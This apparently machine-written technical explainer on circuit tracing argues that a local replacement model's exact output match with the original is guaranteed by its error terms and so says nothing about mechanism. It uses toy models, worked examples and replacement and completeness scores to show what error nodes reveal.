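# Exact output matching in circuit tracing: why it is no evidence about mechanism, and what error nodes reveal

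## What circuit tracing builds and what it is meant to show

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model produced a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe a neural network's internal computation in terms people can follow. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the technique and developed it on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

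A typical use of circuit tracing is to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Both produce the same output, so we can't tell from the output which one the model used. Circuit tracing produces a diagram called an attribution graph, in which an intermediate "Texas" step would appear as a node between "Dallas" and "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found such a node, along with a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses it.

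The graph depicts Claude 3.5 Haiku only indirectly, though. Researchers build a substitute for the model out of more readable parts, specifically for that one prompt, and the graph depicts this substitute.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From there on, every token position has a running vector known as the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write layer $l$ as two additions, one for attention (with several "heads" $h$ working side by side) and one for the MLP:

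$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\!\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\right)$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. This makes it possible to attribute parts of a result to individual terms in the sum.

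Attention moves information between token positions. Each head does this in two separable steps, which interpretability researchers call the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit computes attention weights that determine which earlier positions the head reads from. The OV circuit passes what the head reads through a fixed linear map and copies the result to the current position. Computing the weights is nonlinear, but if we hold them at known values, the copying is purely linear.

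The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Before the vector enters a layer, normalization divides it by a denominator that depends on the vector itself, so this step is also nonlinear. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

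### From neurons to features

Explaining a model's computation neuron by neuron works badly because a typical neuron fires on many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several neurons.

Researchers train a second, much wider network alongside the model, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero on any given input. The network's units are called features. People label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. One feature might be labeled "Texas" and another "say a capital".

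A sparse autoencoder, the best-known network of this sort, takes in a vector from inside the model and tries to reproduce it. This gives a readable list of the features the vector represents at that point, but it doesn't show how the MLP turned one list into the next. A feature before the MLP can affect a feature after it through a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection varies with the input.

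A transcoder takes in the MLP's *input* and is trained to predict the MLP's *output*. It models a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder models a representation. A transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the MLP's neurons. Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction it reads, and a decoder vector, the direction it writes. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that a feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same position is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for a sparse autoencoder.

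### The cross-layer transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues used per-layer transcoders (PLTs), in which a feature that reads at layer 5 writes only to layer 5's MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They did this partly to keep the graph simpler. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and a CLT can represent this with one feature, while a PLT needs a separate feature for each repetition.

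Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the true output of that layer's MLP. The feature activations at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ holds the encoder vectors, and JumpReLU leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The reconstruction of the MLP output adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

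$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. One penalizes the gap between reconstruction and truth, and the other penalizes activity:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c \,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

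Here $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so a strongly active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. A heavier penalty makes the explanation shorter but the reconstruction worse.

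Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the order of a hundred features are active at any token position. They estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip, which helps explain why much of the open work uses PLTs.

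### Three models that are easy to confuse

Once a CLT exists, three different models are in play, and a good deal of misreading comes from running them together.

| | MLP outputs | Attention patterns and normalization denominators | Top token on a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | What the neurons compute | Free to vary | The behavior to explain |
| Replacement model | The transcoder's reconstruction | Free to vary | Often differs from the original's |
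| Local replacement model | The reconstruction plus a stored error term | Frozen at the original's values on this prompt | Always the same as the original's |

In the replacement model, the transcoder's reconstruction replaces the output of every MLP. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, its top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had picked those prompts to be nontrivial, keeping only tokens that the original predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors compound across layers because a small error at layer 3 shifts the input at layer 4, so the transcoder there works on a vector unlike those it was trained on. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, an independent reimplementation, reports 59% token accuracy for a CLT on the much older GPT-2 Small, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's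 results. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field, still quotes the 50% figure.

The local replacement model belongs to a single prompt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who carried circuit tracing over to image generators, give the clearest recipe for it, in the form of three substitutions that leave the output alone. Normalization keeps the denominators that the original model produced on this input. Attention keeps the original's patterns, so that only the linear copying remains. And each MLP gives way to its transcoder plus an error term, which is whatever the transcoder got wrong here:

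$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

The error term is a stored vector, so it stays fixed when something upstream changes. Because it supplies exactly what the features missed, the local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and logits on that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model is "local" because the error terms and attention patterns differ from prompt to prompt. If one word of the input changes, both have to be taken from a new run of the original model.

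### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows what happens inside the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues introduce it with an example in which the 18-layer model completes an invented acronym. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model outputs "DAG".

The token nodes at the bottom of the graph hold the embeddings of "Digital", "Analytics" and the rest of the prompt. Each output node at the top represents a likely next token, such as "DAG". The feature nodes in between represent the features active on this prompt, each at a specific token position. The error nodes are among the feature nodes and carry the error terms, one for each layer and position.

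An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight connecting the two. That weight adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector that passes only through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4, and the weight from it to a feature for starting an acronym with D is 0.5. The edge is then worth 2. An error node's edge works in the same way, with the stored error vector taking the place of the activation and decoder.

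All the edges into a feature sum to its preactivation, which JumpReLU compares with a threshold. The graph therefore gives a complete arithmetic account of how active each feature is in the local replacement model. But a large part of a feature's input may come from an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from "DAG" ends if it reaches one. The replacement score and the completeness score measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes.

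In the acronym graph, most of the interesting structure is in three paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and these promote a "say DAG" feature and the "DAG" logit. The "Analytics" features act on the output mostly through "say \_A", "say DA\_" and "say DAG" features, all in layer 13 or later. Other features, which represent being inside an acronym or an N at its start, promote "DAG" directly. The word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

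The published diagram is much simpler than the raw graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behavior explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges usually remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For example, three features fire on "Digital", each in different contexts or for a different capitalization, and researchers group them together because only the initial D matters here.

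### Where the error nodes came from

Error nodes are older than attribution graphs of this kind. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It wrote each internal vector as the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$, and gave the errors their own nodes alongside the features. The errors accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance, and removing those in the residual stream badly disrupted the model. With better autoencoders, less of the total effect ran through error nodes, and Marks and colleagues suggested that this share could measure an autoencoder's quality.

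Later that year, Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to get cleaner connections between features, but their circuits left out whatever the transcoders failed to capture. Their algorithm starts from a feature, finds the earlier features and attention heads that contribute most to it, and repeats the process from those. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues combined the linear feature-to-feature edges from the transcoder work with the error nodes from the earlier work.

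The method spread quickly once the code was public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library in May 2025, with a web interface on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, where anyone can enter a prompt and get a graph. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which handles models of up to 14 billion parameters and accepts both PLTs and CLTs. The research group EleutherAI wrote a separate library called Attribute, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) covers training CLTs. By the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed the field in a joint post from five organizations, Neuronpedia users had generated more than 7,000 graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used circuit-tracer on the open Qwen-3 models. In the 14-billion-parameter version, it found that features for "accountant" were already active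 when the model had to choose between "a" and "an" before that word.

Findings like these are claims about Qwen-3 or Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the graphs behind them come from local replacement models. A local replacement model produces exactly the same logits as the original, but its error terms guarantee this on every prompt, so the match is no evidence about how the original works.

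## Why the outputs have to match

The outputs are guaranteed to match because researchers run the original model first. They compute the error terms from that run, so they know the correct output of every MLP on that prompt before they run the local replacement model.

### The match, layer by layer

A short proof by induction shows that the stored corrections are enough to make the outputs match. Let $x_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream entering layer $\ell$ of the original model, across all token positions, and let $x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell)}$ be the stream after that layer's attention. A tilde marks the corresponding quantities in the substitute. For now, attention and normalization stay live, meaning the substitute computes them from its own residual stream.

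Let $T^{\ell}$ be the function that produces the reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s MLP output. With a CLT, $T^{\ell}$ depends on the stream at every layer from 1 to $\ell$. The error term is whatever $T^{\ell}$ gets wrong on the original model's own activations:

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - T^{\ell}\!\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(1)}, \ldots, x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The substitute then computes

$$\tilde{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell)} = \tilde{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}\!\left(\tilde{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad \tilde{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell)} + T^{\ell}\!\left(\tilde{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(1)}, \ldots, \tilde{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell)}\right) + e^{\ell}$$

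The original model does the same, except that it adds the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$ where the substitute adds $T^{\ell}$ and $e^{\ell}$.

Both models start from the same token embeddings, so their streams agree at the first layer. Suppose they agree at every layer up to $\ell$. Attention at layer $\ell$ is the same function in both models and receives the same input, so it returns the same output, and $\tilde{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell)}$. The features now read exactly the vectors they read when the researchers computed the error term, so they produce exactly the same reconstruction. Writing $T^{\ell}$ for that shared value, we get

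$$\tilde{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell)} + T^{\ell} + \left(y^{\ell} - T^{\ell}\right) = x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell)} + y^{\ell} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell+1)}$$

The streams therefore also agree at layer $\ell + 1$ and, by the same argument, at every later layer. Both models compute logits from the final stream in the same way, so their logits are equal.

The reconstruction appears in this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This holds for any deterministic $T^{\ell}$ that returns a vector of the right length, even one that doesn't resemble the MLP.

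The proof covers only the prompt that the error terms came from, which is easy to forget. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on LessWrong, explains that error nodes make the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly, and calls the result "a fully equivalent model". Hanna and Ameisen more carefully say that the two models behave identically only on the given input.

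### What the error terms do and what freezing does

The local replacement model also has frozen attention patterns and normalization denominators, but the outputs would match without the freezing, since the proof holds when both are computed live. Live attention computes its patterns from the residual stream. On this prompt, the substitute's stream equals the original's at every layer, so the patterns are equal too, and freezing them at the original's values does not change them.

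Hanna and Ameisen first use transcoders and error terms to build a model that behaves like the original on the input. They then freeze the rest of the model to remove nonlinearities.

The nonlinearities are a problem because they can make one feature's contribution depend on which other features are active. Suppose the residual stream at some position is the sum of two features' contributions, at right angles to each other, with lengths 3 and 4, and normalization divides by the length of the whole vector, which is 5. The shorter contribution then reaches the next layer with length 0.6. If we remove the longer one, the denominator falls to 3 and the shorter contribution reaches the next layer with length 1, although its feature has not changed. So no single number describes how much that feature contributes unless we hold the denominator fixed. Holding it at 5 keeps the contribution at 0.6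 whether or not the other feature is active.

Attention causes the same difficulty, since a feature can change both what a head copies and which positions it attends to. Freezing the attention patterns and the denominators treats them as constants, which gives each edge in the attribution graph a definite weight but leaves out every effect that runs through them.

*ADAG* (2026), which traces circuits through a model's MLP neurons, makes the same trade. It linearizes the model without changing the forward pass on the given input. Multiplying each input by its gradient now gives attributions that sum to the quantity they are meant to explain.

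We can combine the two ingredients in four ways:

| Error terms | Attention and normalization | Same output as the original on the prompt? | Linear effects between features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Live | Not in general | No |
| None | Frozen | Not in general | Yes |
| Added | Live | Always | No |
| Added | Frozen | Always | Yes |

The top row is the replacement model and the bottom row is the local replacement model. The output column depends only on the error terms, and the linearity column depends only on freezing.

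In practice, freezing attention can slightly disturb the match. Mazur and colleagues froze it in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. The original model computes attention with an optimized GPU routine that adds numbers in a different order from their recomputation, and in 16-bit arithmetic the order affects the rounding. They had to store a further correction for the difference in each attention block.

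### A toy model and an empty dictionary

A model with a single number in its residual stream is enough to show how little the match requires. It has two layers, no attention and no normalization. Each layer adds the output of one neuron:

$$r_1 = r_0 + \text{ReLU}(r_0), \qquad \text{output} = r_1 + \text{ReLU}(r_1 - 1)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At input $r_0 = 2$, the neuron in layer 1 outputs 2, so $r_1 = 4$. The neuron in layer 2 outputs 3, and the final output is 7.

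A transcoder's dictionary is the set of features it has learned. Suppose the dictionary is empty, so that every reconstruction is 0. The error terms are then $2 - 0 = 2$ and $3 - 0 = 3$. The local replacement model starts at 2, adds 2 to get 4, and adds 3 to get 7. It matches the original exactly, even though it has no features and only adds the recorded outputs of the two neurons.

The recorded error terms fail as soon as the input changes. At input 3, the original model computes $3 + 3 = 6$ and then $6 + 5 = 11$. The substitute still uses the error terms from input 2, so it computes $3 + 2 + 3 = 8$.

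We can also give each layer one feature that fires exactly when the neuron fires but subtracts what the neuron would have added. At input 2 the reconstructions are $-2$ and $-3$, and the error terms are 4 and 6. The substitute computes $2 - 2 + 4 = 4$ and then $4 - 3 + 6 = 7$, so it again matches exactly. Its attribution graph would show two features pushing the output down, although the neurons they stand for push it up.

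| Dictionary | Error terms, from input 2 | Output at input 2 | Output at input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | None | 7 | 11 |
| Correct features | 0 and 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Empty | 2 and 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Sign-reversed features | 4 and 6 | 7 | 7 |

A reader who saw only the outputs at input 2 couldn't tell these dictionaries apart. A careful reader who also saw the error terms would be suspicious of the sign-reversed one, because its error terms are at least as large as the numbers they correct.

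The same is true of any dictionary in a real model. The outputs still match if the dictionary has random, untrained weights, or if it was trained for a different language model and its vectors have the right length. The induction proof covers all these cases because the reconstruction cancels, whatever it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the local replacement model as matching the original's activations exactly "while decomposing it into interpretable CLT features". The match does not require the decomposition, since an empty dictionary gives an exact match without any decomposition.

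When the code that Mazur and colleagues use computes a graph's edges, it returns the recorded MLP outputs directly instead of running the transcoders forward. It can do this because reconstruction plus error always equals the recorded output, and it saves a pass through every transcoder. Computing the edges still requires the features' recorded activations and decoder vectors, but the local replacement model's output on that prompt is the same whether or not a transcoder takes part in computing it.

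Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated function with a simpler one around a chosen base point. Both match the original at the base point and diverge from it farther away. The match at the base point is built into the approximation, so we learn nothing about the function from it.

A first-order Taylor approximation, however, matches the function's slope at the base point as well as its value, while the local replacement model's error terms guarantee only the value. Near input 2, the toy model's output rises by 4 for every unit of input. The replacement's output rises by 1 with the empty dictionary and doesn't rise at all with the sign-reversed features. The slope depends on the features, and we would need to know it to say how the model responds to a change. In an appendix, Ameisen and colleagues write that the error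 terms and frozen attention ensure that the local replacement model and the original model agree "under zero-size perturbations".

### How much evidence the match provides

Bayes' rule gives this argument an exact form. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that the features do the same work, in the same way, as the original model's MLPs, and let $M$ be the observation that the outputs match on the prompt. Then

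$$\frac{P(F \mid M)}{P(\text{not } F \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid F)}{P(M \mid \text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}$$

The fraction right after the equals sign is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favors a hypothesis. If the code works, the outputs match with probability 1 whether $F$ is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore $1/1 = 1$, and the match doesn't change the odds of $F$. Someone who gave $F$ a 30% chance before seeing the match should still give it 30% afterwards. More prompts don't help, since a thousand matches multiply the odds by $1^{1000} = 1$.

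By contrast, a correct token from the uncorrected replacement model is evidence that its features are faithful, because a model with unfaithful features would often get the token wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would produce the right token on 90% of prompts of some kind if its features were faithful, and on 30% if they were unfaithful. One correct token then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability that the features are faithful from 30% to about 56%.

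Researchers train their dictionaries to imitate the MLPs, which makes the features more likely to be right than those of an empty or random dictionary. But this was true before anyone compared the outputs, so it belongs in the prior odds, and the match adds no further evidence. Reconstruction error is a better measure of training quality. Ameisen and colleagues report an average normalized error of about 11.5% for the largest CLT for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet the local replacement models of both reproduce their originals' logits exactly.

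*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two measures of a dictionary, reconstruction and replacement. Reconstruction is how closely the transcoder's output approximates the MLP's. Replacement is how closely the whole model behaves like the original when transcoders replace its MLPs, which the paper measures by how often the top tokens agree and how far apart the two models' probabilities are. Replacement matters because the substitute should be able to explain the behavior on its own. A bad dictionary scores badly on both measures. The exact match of a local replacement model measures neither reconstruction nor replacement, because every layer is corrected using a recording of the original model.

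*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that we can't compute a model's output from an attribution graph without access to the original model. The graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them. For the toy model with an empty dictionary, the graph consists of an input worth 2 and error nodes worth 2 and 3. These add up to 7, but we couldn't use the graph to work out that the output is 11 when the input is 3.

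The edge weights have the same status. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks pack many features into few dimensions, reviews the formula for one transcoder feature's direct effect on another. It notes that the part of the effect that depends only on the weights is a property of the substitute, and is a property of the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP. It also notes that the formula does not bound how far an approximation error might change the attribution.

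Other evaluations can also mislead, though less completely. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. It took an experiment to reveal that weakness, whereas we know in advance that even a random dictionary will match the outputs exactly.

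### What an exact match is good for

Ameisen and colleagues, who invented the method, acknowledge that matching activations and logits don't guarantee shared mechanisms. They didn't add the error terms to show that the mechanisms match. They treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses and test some of these hypotheses by perturbing features in the original model.

One reason for the error terms was to stop errors from compounding. Suppose the toy model's features are the right ones but come out 10% too weak. Without error terms, layer 1 adds 1.8 instead of 2, so $r_1$ is 3.8. Layer 2 should add 3 but adds only 2.52, because its own feature is too weak and its input is 3.8 instead of 4. The output is 6.32, which is 0.68 too low. The two features' own errors account for 0.2 and 0.3 of this, and the remaining 0.18 comes from the wrong input to layer 2. In a model with dozens of layers, errors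 inherited from earlier layers can far exceed the features' own errors. With error terms, every feature reads the original model's residual stream.

The error corrections also keep the graph tied to the model that people want to explain. The feature activations in the graph are computed from the original model's own activations, and the logit at the top is the one the original produced. Without the corrections, the replacement model often picks a different top token, and a graph of its computation would then trace the origins of a token that the original didn't favor. The error nodes also show how large the transcoder's errors are.

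The match is also useful as a test of the code. If the implementation is correct, the outputs have to match, so a clear mismatch means that something is broken. Perhaps the program added an error term at the wrong token position, or used the denominator from a different layer. A match is evidence that the code works, with a likelihood ratio above 1, because many bugs would prevent it.

Some mistakes don't stop the outputs from matching. If somebody accidentally loads the layer 6 transcoder into layer 5, the program computes the error terms with that same wrong transcoder, so they absorb the mistake along with every other reconstruction error. The outputs still match, even though the graph is meaningless. The test catches errors in how the program stores and restores the pieces, but it doesn't show whether the transcoder is the right one.

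Mazur and colleagues ran this test on FLUX.1[schnell], which produces an image in four steps that gradually remove noise. For 512 prompts, they substituted the local replacement model for the original at one step at a time and compared the results before the final conversion to pixels. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, averaged 0.9854 for swaps at the first step and 1.0000 for swaps at the last. They attribute the shortfall to rounding, which later steps amplify if the swap comes early. The average was 0.7839 when they used all 32 transcoders at every step without corrections, and only this figure depends on how good the transcoders are.

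They also check the arithmetic of each graph. Since an image has no next token, their graphs explain the preactivation $h^*$ of one chosen feature. They set aside a constant part $b^*_{\text{eff}}$, which collects biases and similar terms. The edges from all sources, meaning features, error terms and inputs, must then add up to the rest:

$$h^* - b^*_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{\text{sources}} A_{\text{source} \to f^*}$$

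Mazur and colleagues call this the conservation invariant. The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic when every edge is included. Their program discards very small edges to save space, which leaves a gap that they measure as a percentage of the left side. The gap averaged 7.86% for 51 features in the image part of the model and 5.14% for 35 features in the text part. When they repeated four of the cases in 32-bit arithmetic, the gap changed by at most 0.35 percentage points, so nearly all of it came from the discarded edges. Pruning the graphs for readability raised the averages to 12.38% and 9.13%.

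Readers can use these figures to see how much of the full sum the published graph leaves out, but not whether the features are right. In the toy model with sign-reversed features, the contributions to the output are 2 from the input, $-2$ and $-3$ from the features, and 4 and 6 from the error terms. They add up to 7, which equals the model's output, so the gap is zero.

Mazur and colleagues describe the conservation check as a numerical sanity check and warn that an internally consistent graph might still mispredict what happens in the original model. They test this by removing features from the original FLUX.1[schnell] rather than from the local replacement model, where any such experiment would agree with the graph by definition.

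## Measuring how much of a graph comes from error nodes

The toy model's dictionaries all gave the same output at input 2, but their error terms were very different. Ameisen and colleagues use two numbers, the replacement score and the completeness score, to measure how much of an attribution graph's output traces back to error nodes. Both scores can be low even when the outputs match exactly.

The replacement score describes one attribution graph, and so one prompt, with the error terms included. Despite its name, it does not measure the accuracy of the replacement model.

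### Influence along every path

An edge records only a direct effect. An error node in layer 3 might have no edge to the output and still affect it strongly, because it feeds a feature in layer 6 that feeds another in layer 12. Ameisen and colleagues include these indirect effects by adding up the influence along every path through the graph.

They start by dropping the sign of each edge weight. Then they divide each edge into a node by the total of all edges into that node, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. If a feature has incoming edges of 6, −3 and 1, its normalized inputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These values form a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, with a row for each target node $t$ and a column for each source node $s$:

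$$\mathbf{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{u} |A_{u \to t}|}$$

where $A_{s \to t}$ is the original edge weight.

The strength of a path is the product of the normalized values along it. Multiplying $\mathbf{A}$ by itself gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, multiplying by $\mathbf{A}$ again gives the three-edge paths, and so on. The sum is the indirect influence matrix:

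$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \mathbf{A})^{-1} - I$$

Edges only run forward through the layers, so paths have a maximum length and the series stops after finitely many terms. The matrix inverse is a quick way to compute the series' sum.

A graph usually has several output nodes. By default, Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. The influence of a node $n$ on the output is therefore an average over the output nodes $k$, weighted by their probabilities $p_k$:

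$$I(n) = \sum_{k} p_k\, \mathbf{B}_{k,n}$$

When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it gives "basketball" a probability of about 65% and "golf" about 7%, so paths to "basketball" count roughly ten times as much as paths to "golf".

The replacement score $R$ compares the influence that starts at tokens with the influence that starts at error nodes:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I(n)}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I(n) + \sum_{\text{errors}} I(n)}$$

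The completeness score $C$ concerns single steps. Let $\varepsilon(n)$ be the share of node $n$'s normalized inputs that comes directly from error nodes. Then

$$C = \frac{\sum_n v(n)\,\bigl(1 - \varepsilon(n)\bigr)}{\sum_n v(n)}$$

where the weight $v(n)$ is $I(n)$ for a feature and $p_n$ for an output node.

Both scores can be understood through a random walk that starts at the output and steps backwards along incoming edges, choosing each edge with a probability equal to its normalized weight. The walk ends when it reaches a node with no inputs, which must be a token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token, and the completeness score is the probability that a typical single step avoids the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit", since a feature with 90% of its input from other features raises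 the score even if the paths behind those features soon lead to error nodes.

Neither score covers the way the model chose its attention patterns, because the graph takes those patterns as given.

### A small graph worked by hand

For example, a graph might have one output node, the logit, and two features, F1 and F2. The logit has incoming edges of size 7 from F2, 2 from an error node and 1 from a token, so its normalized inputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. F2 gets 0.5 of its input from F1, 0.2 from a token and 0.3 from another error node. F1 gets all its input from a token.

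| Node | Influence on the logit | Share of its own input from error nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 (its own weight) | 0.2 |
| F2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| F1 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0 |
| Tokens, together | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.59 | No inputs |
| Error nodes, together | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41 | No inputs |

The influence of the tokens and that of the error nodes add up to 1, since every walk ends at one or the other. The replacement score is therefore 0.59. For completeness, we average over the logit, F2 and F1:

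$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.35 \times 1}{1 + 0.7 + 0.35} = \frac{1.64}{2.05} = 0.80$$

On average, 80% of a node's input comes from tokens and features, but only 59% of the influence on the logit can be traced back to the prompt. Of the other 41%, 20 percentage points come from the direct error edge into the logit and 21 from the error node that feeds into F2.

The completeness score depends on which nodes enter the average. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so none of their input comes from error nodes, and a program that applies the formula to every row of the matrix would treat them as fully explained. Their combined influence is 1, so including them would raise the score from 0.80 to 2.64/3.05, or 0.87. It would be odd for an error node to raise a completeness score, but it is easy to write a program that does this by accident. Running a library on this small graph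 will show which convention it follows, since it will return either 0.80 or 0.87. The replacement score is 0.59 either way.

In the toy model, the scores distinguish correct features from an empty dictionary, which the output match cannot do. With correct features, there is no error, so both scores are 1. With an empty dictionary, 2 of the output of 7 comes from the input and 5 comes from error nodes, so both scores are 2/7, or about 0.29.

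### Why longer paths lower the replacement score

Ameisen and colleagues compare two sets of 10 million features for the 18-layer model, one in a CLT and one in PLTs. They link to example graphs to show what different scores look like. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", they list these figures:

| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
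|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

They also plot average scores for unpruned graphs over 260 pretraining prompts, a sample kept small because each graph takes a lot of compute. Moving from PLTs to a CLT improves these averages more than any other change in method. Adding features also helps a lot, though with diminishing returns.

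The two completeness scores for the telephone prompt are almost equal, but the replacement scores are far apart. Most of that difference comes from path length, because each extra edge is another chance for a path to reach an error node. In a second pair of example graphs, for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output has 2.3 edges with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs.

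A rough estimate, which is not in Ameisen and colleagues' paper, shows that this is about enough to explain the gap. If every step avoids error nodes with a probability equal to the completeness score, independently of the other steps, a path survives with probability

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \quad \text{for the CLT}, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40 \quad \text{for the PLTs}$$

The reported replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. The close agreement is partly luck, because the completeness scores and path lengths come from different prompts, and real steps are not independent or equally likely to lead to an error node. The hand-worked graph gives a cleaner test. Its token paths average 2.42 edges, weighted by strength, and $0.80^{2.42}$ is 0.58, close to its replacement score of 0.59.

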